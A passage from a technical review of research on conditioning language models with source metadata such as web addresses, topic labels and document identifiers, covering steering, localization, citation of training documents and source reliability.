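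These are single runs, and the differences are small. Five worked examples also show the form of the task as well as lengthening the prompt. A model trained with labels may be better at using whatever comes before a question, because it had useful information there throughout training. Testing longer prompts without worked examples would separate the effect of length from the effect of the examples.

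MeCo's published gains can't settle the matter, because the main comparisons with ordinary training all put five examples in the prompt. A single short question from a user is more like the test without examples, where addresses brought a gain of only 0.2 points. Gao and colleagues also did not study what happens after the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

Higuchi and colleagues conclude from their results that labels should not reveal much more than the model could infer from a typical prompt. *Beyond URLs* found that detailed labels worked better than coarse ones, but both could be right for the prompts on which the researchers tested them. The ordinary model's scores in *Beyond URLs* are identical, on every benchmark, to its five-example scores in the earlier paper, so the advice to use detailed labels rests on tests with long prompts.

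### What the activations contain

If labels help a model to organise its knowledge, a document's topic should be easier to read from the model's activations. Fan and colleagues tested this with probes in *Beyond URLs*. They gave each model documents without labels and took its activations at the 100th token, or at the last token of shorter documents. They then trained a small neural network to predict the topic from these activations. They used 20,000 documents, spread evenly over 20 topics, and held back a tenth for testing. They also trained two other probes, one to predict a document's quality level and one to predict which of 13 authors wrote a newspaper article.

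On all three tasks, the probes did worst with the ordinary model. For authorship, they did best with models trained with web addresses or with freely worded descriptions of topic and format. For quality, they did best with models trained with addresses or the two-digit quality score. For topic, the best models included one trained with the detailed quality score in front of the document and one with the web address after it, although neither had received a topic label. Fan and colleagues find no consistent pattern in the topic results and suggest that the task is too hard to give a clear signal.

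Better organisation does not seem to be enough to improve answers. Topic was easier to read from models with coarse labels in front than from the ordinary model, but those labels did not raise benchmark scores. Detailed labels improved the topic probe only modestly more, yet raised benchmark scores by 0.6 points or more. The probes therefore support the idea that labels change what a model represents, but not that this change produces the gain. Showing that would require altering the representation directly and seeing whether the answers got worse.

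These results also seem to conflict with the grammar study, where labels made hidden information harder to read, but text length explains most of the conflict. A hundred tokens is a long prompt by that study's standards, and on long prompts its labelled models had nearly caught up with the ordinary model. They had not overtaken it, so some disagreement remains. This may come from the kind of probe, since Fan and colleagues used a small network and Higuchi and colleagues used a linear classifier, or from the difference between web pages and strings of symbols. Probing the web models after five or ten tokens would directly test the effect of length.

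### What theory can explain

Two theoretical papers appeared at about the same time as MeCo. *On the Power of Context-Enhanced Learning in LLMs* (Zhu, Panigrahi and Arora, 2025) analyses training in which helpful text precedes an exercise and is excluded from the loss, as the address is in MeCo. The exercise is to translate a string through a chain of invented languages. Each step shifts the string by one character and then replaces every pair of characters according to a phrasebook. After d steps, each character of the result depends on 2d characters of the original, so a single example gives very little information about any particular phrasebook entry.

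Zhu and colleagues prove that if the model sees only originals and final translations, the number of examples needed grows exponentially with d for a broad class of methods that includes ordinary gradient-based training. If the phrasebooks are in the context and the trainer removes entries one at a time, a search procedure in a simplified model needs a number of examples that grows only slightly faster than d. When only one entry is missing, any error must come from that entry, and an alphabet of ten characters leaves 100 candidates for it. For gradient descent, the method developers use, this second result is proved only for chains of two steps.

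An experiment with a three-billion-parameter Llama model and five steps agreed with the theory. Training with phrasebooks in the context needed about a tenth as many examples as training without them. Leaving out a random 20% of the relevant entries each time was enough for the model to learn to translate perfectly without a phrasebook. It failed if the entries were always complete, because it never had to learn them. It also failed if the entries were wrong, or if it had not first learned to use such phrasebooks.

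The failure with complete phrasebooks resembles the drop in scores when Gao and colleagues put addresses on every document. In both cases the model came to depend on something that was missing from the test. But the comparison doesn't fit the random codes. A wrong phrasebook is useless because the exercise requires the knowledge a phrasebook contains, whereas a random code worked as well as a real name despite containing nothing that a document needs. The theory fits better with the last part of a full address, which often summarises the page.

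A model can also learn from such context without being able to repeat it. When Zhu and colleagues asked the trained model for individual phrasebook entries, it was right 0% of the time for the first four phrasebooks and 0.2% for the last, compared with 1% for guessing. By analogy, a model may benefit from training on addresses and still be unable to name them.

In the other paper, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory for Conditional Generative Modeling on Multiple Data Sources*, ask when one model for several labelled sources beats a separate model for each. They derive an upper limit on the error in both cases. With K sources, the limit for the joint model divided by the limit for separate models is

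√(1 − ((K − 1)/K) · β),

where β runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much the sources have in common. With ten sources and β = 0.5, the ratio is about 0.74, so the joint model's limit is 26% lower. It falls further as sources become more numerous or more alike. In eight comparisons with image generators, where each category of picture counted as a source, the joint model did better every time, by between 1% and 10%.

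In Wang and colleagues' theory, a label is only an index that identifies the source, so a random code would work as well as a name. In that respect the theory fits MeCo's results better than the phrasebooks do. Wang and colleagues show why pooling related sources helps, but the models on both sides of their comparison are given the source of every example. Their theory therefore doesn't cover the comparison that matters for MeCo, between a pooled corpus with labels and the same corpus without them.

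## Naming a source in the prompt to change the answer

If a model was trained on documents with web addresses in front, a user can write an address above a question, and the model continues as if the text came from that site. Gao and colleagues call this conditional inference. Without an address, the model has to infer from the prompt what kind of text it is continuing. *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that whoever writes the prompt then controls what the model infers. A few sentences in the style of the discussion site Reddit may be enough to make the model write like a Reddit user.

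### Source codes in CTRL

Before MeCo, in *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) trained a 1.63-billion-parameter model on 140 gigabytes of text in which every sequence began with a control code. Most codes named a source or genre, such as Wikipedia, Books, Reviews or one of 45 Reddit forums. Given the code for reviews and the opening "A knife", the model wrote that the knife did its job well and rated it 4.0. With the code for horror stories instead, it wrote about a scream and a spider.

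In one part of the corpus, each document's text also began with its full web address, so Keskar and colleagues could prompt the model with made-up addresses. Given a cnn.com address dated September 2007 and ending in "us-president-meets-british-pm", the model wrote an article about George W. Bush and Tony Blair. Changing the year to 2014 produced Barack Obama and David Cameron, and 2018 produced Donald Trump and Theresa May. The model had learned roughly which names go with which years, but the 2007 article was wrong about Blair, whom Gordon Brown had replaced that June.

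The same model can guess which source a text resembles. Keskar and colleagues computed the probability of a text x after each source code s and then applied Bayes' rule:

p(s | x) ∝ p(x | s) · p(s).

Here p(s) is the prior, the probability of the source before seeing the text. Priors based on each source's share of the training data favoured large sources too heavily, so the researchers gave every source the same prior. This choice can change which source ranks first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sentence has a probability of 10⁻⁹ after the code for a conspiracy forum and 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ after the code for Wikipedia, and that Wikipedia supplied 20 times as much text. With equal priors, the forum is 5 times as likely as Wikipedia to be the source, but with priors based on size, Wikipedia is 4 times as likely as the forum. The ranking with equal priors therefore shows how typical the text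 is of each source, and the top source may not be the one it most probably came from.

Keskar and colleagues stress that the ranking doesn't measure truth either. For "Global warming is a lie." the top three sources were Reddit forums for unpopular opinions, conspiracies and science. Without the full stop, the conspiracy forum dropped out and a forum for simple explanations came first. That forum also came first for "Global warming is a real phenomenon", and the science forum was in the top three for both claims, with or without a full stop. People who disagree often argue in the same places, so opposite claims can have similar sources. The method can also rank only the sources on its list, and each source is a whole site or forum rather than a single document.

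### Invented addresses and benchmark scores

MeCo's training ends on plain text, so the address is optional, whereas CTRL always needed a code. Gao and colleagues could therefore test the same model with and without an address. They invented addresses to suit their ten benchmarks, such as www.factquizmaster.com for OpenBookQA and www.socialskillsassessment.com for Social IQA, and did not try alternatives. With five worked examples in the prompt, adding the addresses raised the 1.6-billion-parameter MeCo model's average score from 56.7 to 57.2. The ordinary model's average hardly changed, from 55.7 to 55.8.

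However, the invented addresses also changed the ordinary model's scores on some benchmarks. They raised its score by 1.3 points on CommonsenseQA and 1.9 on TruthfulQA, about as much as they raised MeCo's (1.4 and 1.6). On the easier of two sets of school science questions, www.sciencestudyquiz.com lowered both models' scores by more than a point. An ordinary model's training text includes web addresses, so a word like "quiz" in an address can presumably affect its answers. Most of MeCo's advantage came from three benchmarks: PIQA, Social IQA and WinoGrande.

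A single address had larger effects when Gao and colleagues left out the worked examples (zero-shot). They compared two real sites, a trivia site and 4chan, an anonymous message board known for offensive posts:

| Address in front of the question | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.6 | 43.2 | 54.7 | 48.4 |
| boards.4chan.org | 66.7 | 41.1 | 53.6 | 47.8 |
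| www.factmonster.com | 70.7 | 45.7 | 60.9 | 52.4 |

With about 1,000 questions per benchmark, chance could move a score by one or two points. That could explain 4chan's loss of 1.1 points, but not the trivia site's gain of 6.2 points on CommonsenseQA.

The trivia site's address may have helped only by signalling that a quiz question was coming, so the gain doesn't show that the model treats the site as more reliable. Five worked examples, which show the form of the task without naming any source, raised the CommonsenseQA score to 63.8, and the address alone gave about two-thirds of that gain. The small effect of 4chan also fits this explanation better than the idea that the model adopts a site's standard of accuracy. The test left out the ordinary model, so it can't show how much of the gain came from training with addresses.

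Gao and colleagues also had both models write 4,096 short texts, with and without "en.wikipedia.org" in front. Detoxify, an automatic classifier, rated how toxic each text was. The Wikipedia address lowered average toxicity for both models, and the effect was stronger for MeCo. Encyclopedia articles are rarely toxic, so imitating their style would be enough to produce this result. The texts had no other prompt, so the test is weak evidence of how the model would respond to a hostile user.

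### Strengthening the effect of a label

In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi first tried the same thing with their three kinds of label, choosing a suitable label for each benchmark. With five examples in the prompt, adding the kind of label a model was trained with raised its average score from 47.8 to 48.3 for addresses, from 46.6 to 47.0 for quality scores, and from 46.7 to 47.5 for topic and format labels. Topic and format labels brought the largest gain, although training with them had given no benefit over ordinary training.

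They then amplified the labels with a technique from image generation called classifier-free guidance. The model predicts each token twice, once with the label and once without. Its raw scores for the possible tokens, called logits, are combined as

z = z₀ + γ · (zₛ − z₀),

where z₀ is the score without the label, zₛ is the score with it, and γ sets the strength. At γ = 0 the label has no effect, and at γ = 1 the result is the same as putting the label in the prompt. Above 1, the formula exaggerates whatever difference the label makes. In terms of probabilities, each token's new probability is proportional to p₀ · (pₛ/p₀)^γ.

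For example, one test prompt was "Common causes of balance problems in older people include". Suppose, with invented numbers, that the next word is "falls" with probability 0.10 and "medications" with probability 0.02, and that a health label changes these to 0.05 and 0.08. "Falls" was five times as probable as "medications", but the label makes "medications" 1.6 times as probable as "falls". At γ = 1.5, "medications" is about 4.5 times as probable.

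Because guidance alters the probabilities, they no longer express the model's own uncertainty, and benchmarks that compare the probabilities of given answers stop working. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi instead had GPT-4o rate continuations of 50 prompts on health and 50 on history, from 1 to 10, for coherence, accuracy and relevance. They used γ = 1.5:

| Subject and label | Labelled model, no label in prompt | Labelled model, label in prompt | Labelled model, guided | Ordinary model, no label in prompt | Ordinary model, guided |
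|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health, address | 8.19 | 8.14 | 8.70 | 7.98 | 8.12 |
| Health, topic and format | 8.01 | 8.26 | 9.07 | 7.75 | 7.66 |
| Health, quality score | 8.20 | 8.20 | 8.69 | 8.37 | 8.09 |
| History, address | 5.70 | 5.80 | 6.73 | 4.88 | 6.45 |
| History, topic and format | 5.35 | 5.23 | 7.15 | 5.19 | 6.04 |
| History, quality score | 5.36 | 5.67 | 6.45 | 5.52 | 7.04 |

The ordinary model without a label is the same in all three health rows, yet its score varies from 7.75 to 8.37, which gives an idea of the noise. Gains of half a point therefore mean little, but the gains from guidance with topic and format, 1.1 points on health and 1.8 on history, stand out. On history, guidance also helped the ordinary model, which did better than the labelled model when both used the quality score. So guidance can work without special training, though on health the ordinary model gained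 almost nothing from it.

Strong guidance can make a model write false statements. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi gave a model the topic "Fashion & Beauty", the format "Personal Blog" and the opening "Julius Caesar was assassinated because". At guidance strength γ = 0, the model wrote that Caesar was trying to become king. At γ = 2, it gave "his taste in makeup" as the reason, and at γ = 4, it wrote that he "wore too much jewelry".

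Topic and format labels steer a model well even though they don't speed up training, probably because the model soon no longer needs the label when it has a whole document to read. There are 576 combinations of labels, which can carry at most 9.2 bits, so for an ideal predictor a label can save no more than that on average over a whole document. Predicting 500 tokens at a perplexity of 13 takes about 1,850 bits. But a prompt such as "Paris is known for" leaves the subject almost completely open, so the label has a large effect on what follows. Each combination also covers about 170 million training tokens on average, enough for the model to learn well what it stands for. This explains how a label can steer without speeding up training, but not why the freely worded topic labels that Fan and colleagues tried in *Beyond URLs* did speed it up.

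Any fixed set of labels also limits what a user can ask for, and adding a label requires retraining. Castillo and colleagues therefore replaced source names with 844 features of meaning derived from the activations of another language model. A separate part of the network reads the features, and the text cannot alter them. The features can change every 128 tokens, whereas a web address applies to a whole document. Their three-billion-parameter model kept to the chosen features better than comparable models steered by a prompt when later text conflicted with those features. But labelling enough text for a single pass would take about half as much computation as pretraining, while web addresses require no labelling.

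### Answers for the right country

A regional label has a more practical use in answering questions like the one about the start of the school year. *Metadata Conditioned Large Language Models for Localization* (Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos, 2026), an early version of *MAPLE*, tested this with 800 multiple-choice questions about local news, 200 for each of four continents. Two versions of GPT-5.2 wrote the questions, and two people checked the answers. The researchers fine-tuned their news models to follow instructions and counted only the questions that every model answered.

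The model trained with web addresses, countries and continents was more accurate than the one trained without them. It was also about as accurate as Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a Meta model trained on far more text, partly because the questions were about facts likely to appear in news from the period the corpus covers. The prompts combined a country and continent with one of ten invented addresses, again including www.factquizmaster.com. According to the paper's appendix, the countries and continents in the test prompts were random. If so, naming the right place can't explain why the model trained with labels was more accurate than the one trained without them.

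The later version used the correct country. On questions whose answer depends on a country the question doesn't name, the three-billion-parameter chat model with labels in both training and prompt scored 10.1 points higher than the one without labels. On questions that already name the country, the difference was only 1.4 points. Giving the models the wrong country lowered their accuracy, which confirms that they used the label.

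Adding the label had mixed effects on models trained without labels. On the questions that don't name a country, it raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct by 8.7 points but lowered that of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct by 2.6 points.

In the early version, a model trained only with addresses predicted news text better than one that also received country and continent labels. Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that models can infer the region from the address. Labels could not make up for missing training data, though. When the researchers left out any one continent, predictions got worse with or without labels.

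### Why an invented address works

The address www.factquizmaster.com works even though the site doesn't exist, so the model can't be using anything it learned from that site. But the model receives an unfamiliar address as several tokens, and it has learned from real addresses and ordinary text what tends to follow pieces such as "fact" and "quiz".

The same kind of association can cause errors. When Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi added the address of a medical news site to the prompt "Paris is known for", the model generated text claiming that insulin and X-rays were discovered in Paris. They were discovered in Toronto and Würzburg. With reddit.com, the output described a nonexistent community of actors called "REDdit".

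CTRL probably relies on more than the words in an address. Keskar and colleagues made up two addresses with the same date and the same ending, "star-spotted". Under cnn.com, CTRL wrote about astronomers who had found a rare object in space. Under etonline.com, an entertainment news site, it wrote about the actress Winona Ryder going out with friends. Nothing in "etonline" indicates celebrity news, so the model must have learned the connection from the site's articles or from other pages that mention it. But this is only one example, and the researchers chose it to illustrate the method.

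The random codes from MeCo's experiments could separate the influence of a source's name from that of its articles. A newly invented code would mean nothing to a model trained with such codes, because it shares no words with anything familiar, but the code that stood for Wikipedia during training could still call up what the model had learned from Wikipedia's articles. If that code lowered toxicity as much as the real name does, the effect would come from the articles rather than the name. Gao and colleagues report no such test.

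Even when a model has learned a lot about a site, it may have learned only the site's subjects and style. The trivia site and 4chan differ in subject, format and tone as well as in accuracy, so comparing them can't show which of these differences the model responded to. Isolating the effect of accuracy would require two sites that cover the same subjects in the same format and tone, one accurate and the other not. Putting a site's address in the prompt doesn't guarantee that the answer agrees with anything the site has published.

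## Training a model to cite the documents it learned from

A model that cites must name a training document that supports its answer to a question, whereas a user who writes an address above the question supplies the source. Khalifa and colleagues appear to have been the first to train a language model to cite in this way, using a corpus of invented biographies. Huang and colleagues then tried it on real documents, where the earlier technique barely worked, and found a more compute-intensive one that did better.

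MeCo puts a web address before each training document but leaves the address out of the loss, so the model gets no practice at citing. The address also identifies only a site, such as Wikipedia, not a page. In principle, one could rank sources with Bayes' rule, as CTRL does, but this requires computing the probability of the answer for every candidate, and a training corpus has millions of documents.

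Counting the address in the loss would not be enough either. At the start of a document, the model has seen no text that could identify the document, so it would mainly learn how common each address is. To cite, it has to learn to produce the identifier after a fact.

### Two stages of training

Both groups start from a finished model and train it in two stages. The first is continual pretraining, which is further next-token training on a chosen set of documents. Each document contains its identifier, and the identifier counts in the loss, so the model learns the facts and the identifier together. The second stage is instruction tuning, in which the model practises on example questions. Each comes with an answer and the identifier of a document that supports it. For a question z, an answer r and an identifier c, this stage maximises

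log p(r | z) + log p(c | r, z).

The first term rewards the right answer and the second rewards the right identifier, given the question and the answer.

Writing citation examples for every document in a large corpus would be impractical. Khalifa and colleagues therefore used only half of their documents in the second stage and tested the model on questions about the other half. The first stage had trained the model on the identifiers of those documents, but the model had never been trained to cite them.

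The paper's corpus, BioCite, has 100,000 short documents of about four sentences each. Each document gives a few facts about two to four invented people, such as where they were born, studied or work. One document states that Lora Johnston works at Microsoft Teams and Kyle Goodwin studied at Washington State University, and gives facts about two other people. Its identifier, "bro-goo-aus-joh", combines the first three letters of each surname, with the surnames in random order. When asked where Johnston works, the model should answer "Microsoft Teams" and add that identifier. No other document contains this fact, so only one citation is correct.

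The model was TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters. When it generated a document identifier, the software restricted it to identifiers that exist in the corpus. The model therefore could not invent a reference, the usual failure of models not trained to cite, but it could still choose the wrong one.

### Where to put the identifier

Putting the identifier at the start of each document worked worst. The model learned to recall facts after seeing an identifier. The test questions had no identifiers, so its answers were worse as well as its citations.

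When the identifier came at the end of each document, the model answered well but still could not cite documents from outside the second stage. It had learned to produce an identifier after a complete document, but the test gave it only a single fact.

Putting the identifier after every sentence solved this. The model's first choice was then the right document for 47.3% of the questions it answered correctly. But the repetition increased training tokens by about 80%, and it harmed the model's ability to predict ordinary text more than any other placement did. BioCite's sentences average only 14 tokens, so the increase would be smaller in normal prose.

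Khalifa and colleagues also got a single identifier at the end of each document to work. In the second stage, they trained the model to answer the question, recite the rest of the document, and then give the identifier. When asked where Joslyn Valdez studied, the model answers "Harvard University", continues with the document's next sentence, about Ellie Kemp's career at Apple and Oracle, and then gives the identifier. The recitation recreates the context in which the model first learned the identifier. This also worked for documents outside the second stage and harmed general text prediction less than repeating the identifier did, but the model has to write out part of a document for every citation.

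Even with an identifier after every sentence, the model needed to see several versions of each document, with the sentences in different orders, to learn to cite it. The main experiments used three versions. When the researchers instead copied the facts into other documents, the model's answers improved but its citations did not.

A likely reason is that the identifier is already in the context from the second sentence on, so the model can copy it instead of recalling it. Only the first sentence then teaches the model to recall an identifier from a fact, and reshuffling the sentences puts different facts first. Copying a fact into another document has the opposite effect because it ties the fact to a second identifier.

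### Could the model guess from the surname?

Choosing an identifier that contains letters from the surname in the question, such as "joh" for Lora Johnston, would rarely lead the model to the right document, because BioCite draws on 557 surnames and each one occurs in roughly 500 documents. Khalifa and colleagues also compared the model's ten most probable identifiers for pairs of questions about different people with the same surname. On average, only 8% of the identifiers in the two lists combined appeared in both.

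Better evidence comes from a model trained with random eight-digit numbers as identifiers, which contain no names. It still cited the right document for 39.8% of its correct answers. It also answered 95.9% of questions correctly, compared with 88.8% for the model with surnames. It therefore gave both a right answer and a right citation for 38.2% of all questions, compared with 42.0% for the model with surnames, a smaller difference than the one between their citation rates.

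Most of the citing in this experiment is thus real recall. But the corpus was easy because each kind of fact had a fixed wording. Even so, the model cited documents correctly less often when they contained more facts, which suggests that it would struggle with real documents containing hundreds of facts.

### Passive and active indexing

Huang and colleagues built a benchmark called CitePretrainBench to test citing on real text. Its corpus has about 390 million tokens of Wikipedia articles, web pages from Common Crawl and scientific papers from arXiv. It also includes RepliQA, a set of invented documents that can't have been in the models' original training data. Questions about Wikipedia (ASQA) and web pages (ELI5) require long answers with several citations, while those about the papers (SciQAG) and RepliQA require one fact and have one reference document.

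The identifiers are titles. In a preliminary test, a one-billion-parameter Llama model was given the text of scientific papers and ranked the possible identifiers for each. It ranked the right one first for 53.3% of the papers when the identifiers were titles, at most 32.0% when they were chains of keywords, and 2.0% when they were numbers that grouped similar papers together. Numbers had done much better in BioCite, perhaps because each identifier appeared about 120 times during TinyLlama's training. Many web pages have no usable title or share one with another page, so a language model wrote new titles for them.

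The Wikipedia article "Jack Arnold (director)" can illustrate the methods. Passive indexing puts the title after the article's text, or after every 768 tokens if the text is long. The model trains on the article's sentences followed by "Jack Arnold (director)", and this training doesn't require it to use the title in any other way.

Active indexing adds synthetic questions and answers that do require this. In the forward direction, from source to fact, a language model chooses up to ten important people, places, works or other items from the article and writes questions about each that mention the article's title. For example, one question about the television series *Alias Smith and Jones* is how, according to "Jack Arnold (director)", the series is connected to Arnold's career. The answer is that Arnold directed several episodes.

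In the backward direction, from fact to source, a search program takes a passage from the article and finds related passages in other documents. A language model then writes a question that requires combining these passages without mentioning them. In the answer, each claim is followed by the title of its source document. In an invented example, the question is about film directors who moved into television, and the answer has a sentence about Arnold followed by "Jack Arnold (director)", then a sentence about another director followed by the title of that person's article. The finished model should answer in this form.

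The published forward example also shows a risk of synthetic training text. Its answer dates *Alias Smith and Jones* to the 1950s, but the series ran from 1971 to 1973. The model that wrote the answer probably confused the date of the series with the start of Arnold's television career in 1955. The training text attributes the error to the Wikipedia article, and a model trained on that text may do the same. Huang and colleagues list such errors among the limitations of their method.

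### Results on real documents

The main experiments used Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model with about seven billion parameters. Citation precision is the share of citations that pass an automatic check of support, for the long answers, or match the reference document, for the short ones:

| Training on the documents | ASQA (Wikipedia) | ELI5 (web pages) | SciQAG (papers) | RepliQA (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
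| None, second stage only | 20.0 | 5.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Passive indexing | 24.1 | 8.9 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Title repeated after each fact | 20.5 | 11.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Active, forward only | 26.7 | 18.6 | 23.6 | 12.6 |
| Active, backward only | 31.4 | 28.0 | 30.8 | 21.6 |
| Active, both directions | 30.9 | 29.3 | 32.6 | 24.4 |

Repeating the identifier after each sentence was decisive on BioCite's synthetic biographies but hardly helps with real documents. The answer to a BioCite question is stated in a single sentence. A question about a real document may paraphrase a passage or combine several, and training with an identifier after each original sentence doesn't prepare the model for that.

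Active indexing works much better than passive indexing, and the backward direction contributes most. But it needs much more training. The two directions add 2.75 billion tokens to the original corpus of 390 million, and training took 320 hours on Nvidia H200 chips, compared with 43 for passive indexing. Even then, about two in three citations of papers name the wrong paper. The rate of useful citations may be somewhat higher than this suggests, because in a separate check on RepliQA, 7% of the answers had a citation that supported them but didn't match the reference.

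Larger models cite better. With active indexing, precision on RepliQA rose from 10.5 for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to 30.8 for the 14-billion-parameter one. Size isn't the only factor, since Llama-3.1-8B reached 36.2. GPT-4.1, a much stronger model that had no training on these documents, scored 23.0 on ASQA but zero on web pages and papers. That comparison is unfair to GPT-4.1, because it could output titles that don't exist and could not have learned the web page titles, which a language model had made up.

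Huang and colleagues compared ways of adding training text on RepliQA to find out why active indexing works. Extra passes through the same documents did not help. Paraphrases of the facts helped, but less than active indexing, so the model needs practice using titles as well as varied wording. Precision was still rising when the added text reached 16 times the size of the original.

Training on a small, uniform corpus also damages a model, whether or not the text has identifiers. Training on RepliQA alone raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 6.7 to 32.2 without titles, 54.3 with passive indexing and 26.5 with active indexing. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, fell from 56.0 to between 49 and 51 in every version. The narrow corpus therefore seems to cause most of the damage, and mixing in ordinary web text might prevent much of it.

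### Memorising an identifier and using it

A model can learn which title belongs to a document and still fail to cite it. Huang and colleagues showed this by giving models less and less of the original text and checking how often they put the right title first:

| Training | Whole document | Part of the document | Question and correct answer | Question and the model's own answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
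| Passive indexing | 27.0% | 5.8% | 8.6% | 7.8% |
| Passive indexing, more passes | 74.6% | 10.6% | 6.6% | 6.0% |
| Active indexing | 95.2% | 72.8% | 66.4% | 54.2% |

These models trained only on RepliQA's 7,000 or so documents, so their scores are not comparable with the 24.4 for the full corpus.

More passes of passive indexing nearly tripled the model's success at naming a document from its whole text, but its citations for its own answers got slightly worse. Testing only the first ability would therefore have been misleading. With active indexing, accuracy also drops a lot between the first column and the last. Twelve points of that drop appear only when the model's own answer replaces the correct one, presumably because a wrong answer leads to the wrong document.

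### Guessing from the title

A title describes its document, so a model might choose whichever title sounds closest to the question. This clearly happens with Wikipedia, where an article's title is usually the name of the question's subject. A Llama model with one billion parameters and no extra training on the documents answered only 34.7% of TriviaQA questions correctly, but 59.6% of its citations were right, so it could often name the right article without knowing its contents.

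Huang and colleagues measured how easily the right RepliQA document could be identified from its title. They used a separate program to rank all 6,822 titles by how similar in meaning they were to each question and its answer. The right title ranked 208th on average, and in more than 90% of cases at least one wrong title ranked above it. They then sorted the questions into four groups by the right title's rank. Precision was 55.9% in the easiest group and 40.0% in the hardest, where the right title ranked 761st on average.

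Picking the most similar title can't produce 40% in the hardest group, so the model must have learned links between documents and titles. But it may have linked each title to the document's subject and not to its individual facts. When asked how Boston was addressing unequal access to digital technology, the model gave an answer about subsidised smartphones and cited "Integrative Technologies in Smart City Infrastructure" instead of the right document, "Boston's Infrastructure Development Initiatives: Paving the Way Forward". The decoy articles in *DataDignity*, which keep a document's topic but leave out the facts, would test this more directly than similarity between titles does.

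### Citing from memory or from a search

Retrieval is the obvious alternative to all this training. Huang and colleagues compared the two on RepliQA and varied the quality of the search. In the good condition, the model received the top five passages from a search program that compares meanings. In the poor one, four-fifths of the passages came from a keyword search, which did badly on these documents. The share of questions answered correctly was:

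| Method | Good search | Poor search |
|---|---|---|
| Memory only, active indexing | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Retrieval only | 62.2% | 19.8% |
| Retrieval first, memory and passages if the model finds the passages insufficient | 62.5% | 32.9% |
| Memory and passages together | 59.2% | 36.1% |

Citations followed the same pattern, with memory better when the search was poor and retrieval better when it was good.

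Memory adds almost nothing to retrieval when the search is good, so it is useful mainly as a modest fallback. The instruction-tuned Qwen model answered 24.2% of these questions without training on the documents or retrieving any. Retrieval with a poor search scored below that baseline, and active indexing beat it by less than eight points. A search program can also find a page published this morning, which a model can't cite from memory because the page wasn't in its training data.

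Citing from memory does take less computation per question. According to Huang and colleagues, retrieval needs about 130 times as many input tokens. A citation from memory could also help explain the model's own knowledge, but only if it names the document that the answer came from. A retrieved page can't explain that knowledge, and models also attach retrieved citations to answers that came from memory.

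### Did the cited document cause the answer?

Huang and colleagues argue that after active indexing, a citation is evidence both that the document supports the answer and that the model learned the answer from it, because the model learned each fact together with the document's title. Their results on scientific papers count against this. The model's answers had an average accuracy score of 65.9 with no training on the papers and 66.6 with active indexing, while citation precision rose from 0.6 to 32.6. The model evidently learned to cite papers for answers it could mostly have given anyway. Qwen's original training may have included some of the same papers, so a citation could still name the text from which the model first learned the answer, but the benchmark can't show whether it does.

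The training objective doesn't require the cited document to have caused the answer either. The term log p(c | r, z) rewards an identifier that fits the question and the answer, wherever the answer came from. In 6.2% of the examples in the RepliQA check, the model cited the right document but gave a wrong answer, so it can produce a citation without having used the cited fact.

In BioCite, a correct citation points to the origin of the fact, but only because of how the corpus was built. A model trained on the open web could cite pages just as accurately even if they had no effect on what it learned.

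One can test for a difference by removing the text and training again. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues did this in *Under the Influence* (2026), using small GPT-2-type models and 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia. They tested a model on 3,221 facts that link two things, such as Warsaw and Poland, and it got 20.5% of them right, or about 660. For each of these, they removed every sentence that mentioned both things, and often sentences that mentioned only one. They then trained a second model on the remaining text.

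Accuracy fell by 3.2 points, which understates the effect because the second model also got some facts right that the first had got wrong. Of the roughly 660 facts that the first model got right, the second got 261 wrong, or about 40%. It still got the other 60% right without the sentences that stated them. The exact share is uncertain, because the filter may have missed some sentences that used unusual names and each model was trained only once. But if a model had cited a supporting sentence for each of these retained facts, many of the citations would have been correct and would have pointed to text that the model didn't need.

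Sindlinger and colleagues also estimated which training sentences most influenced the facts that did depend on the removed text. Among the ten highest-ranked sentences for each fact, only 19% mentioned both things in the fact, and 66% mentioned just one. Such estimates are unreliable, but Chang and colleagues found a similar pattern in a much larger model. In their one-step training test, a sentence that stated a fact raised the probability of the right answer by an average of 0.52 percentage points, compared with 0.90 for a sentence that their method ranked as influential.

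A removal test takes little compute when the information is in the prompt, and researchers can even train models on the results. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) gave models a question with a suggested answer, then asked the question four more times without the suggestion. When a model had initially given the suggested answer, they counted the suggestion as influential if the model repeated that answer at most once without it, and as not influential if the model repeated it at least three times.

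Eleven leading models had to state whether they had relied on the suggestion. Their balanced accuracy, the average of their success rates on influential and non-influential suggestions, was between 0.50 and 0.66, where guessing gives 0.50. Zhou and colleagues then took responses from four open models, corrected only the final statement about what the answer relied on, and trained the models on the corrected responses. Balanced accuracy rose to between 0.85 and 0.90. The trained models could also distinguish influential from non-influential suggestions when their answer agreed with the suggestion, so they were not just reporting agreement.

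A model might learn to cite training documents in the same way, naming a document only if its answer would have been different without it. The labels would take far more compute to produce, since removing a document from the training data means training again. Testing many documents at once would reduce the compute needed. One could repeat the training of Huang and colleagues without a random tenth of the documents and the synthetic questions based on them, and then count how many of the answers that had correctly cited those documents the new model no longer gives.

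## Whether models learn more from sources that proved reliable

A source label might also change how much a model learns from the text that follows it. If a source's earlier statements helped a model predict other text, the model might learn more from that source's next statement. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) found a small effect of this kind with invented sources. They call it meta-learning because the model learns how to learn, and implicit because it comes from ordinary next-token training rather than an algorithm designed to produce it.

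In their terms, a model internalises a statement if it answers later questions as if the statement were true. A model that has internalised "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" will tell someone who wants to visit the tower to go to Rome, while one that has only memorised the sentence may repeat it and still direct the visitor to Paris.

### Two tags and 4,000 famous people

Krasheninnikov and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on facts about 4,000 famous people. They wrote six questions about each person, on gender, birth, death, region, occupation and nationality. In most of the questions, they replaced the person's name with a made-up alias. If "xyz" stands for Cleopatra, the answer to "What did xyz do?" is "Queen".

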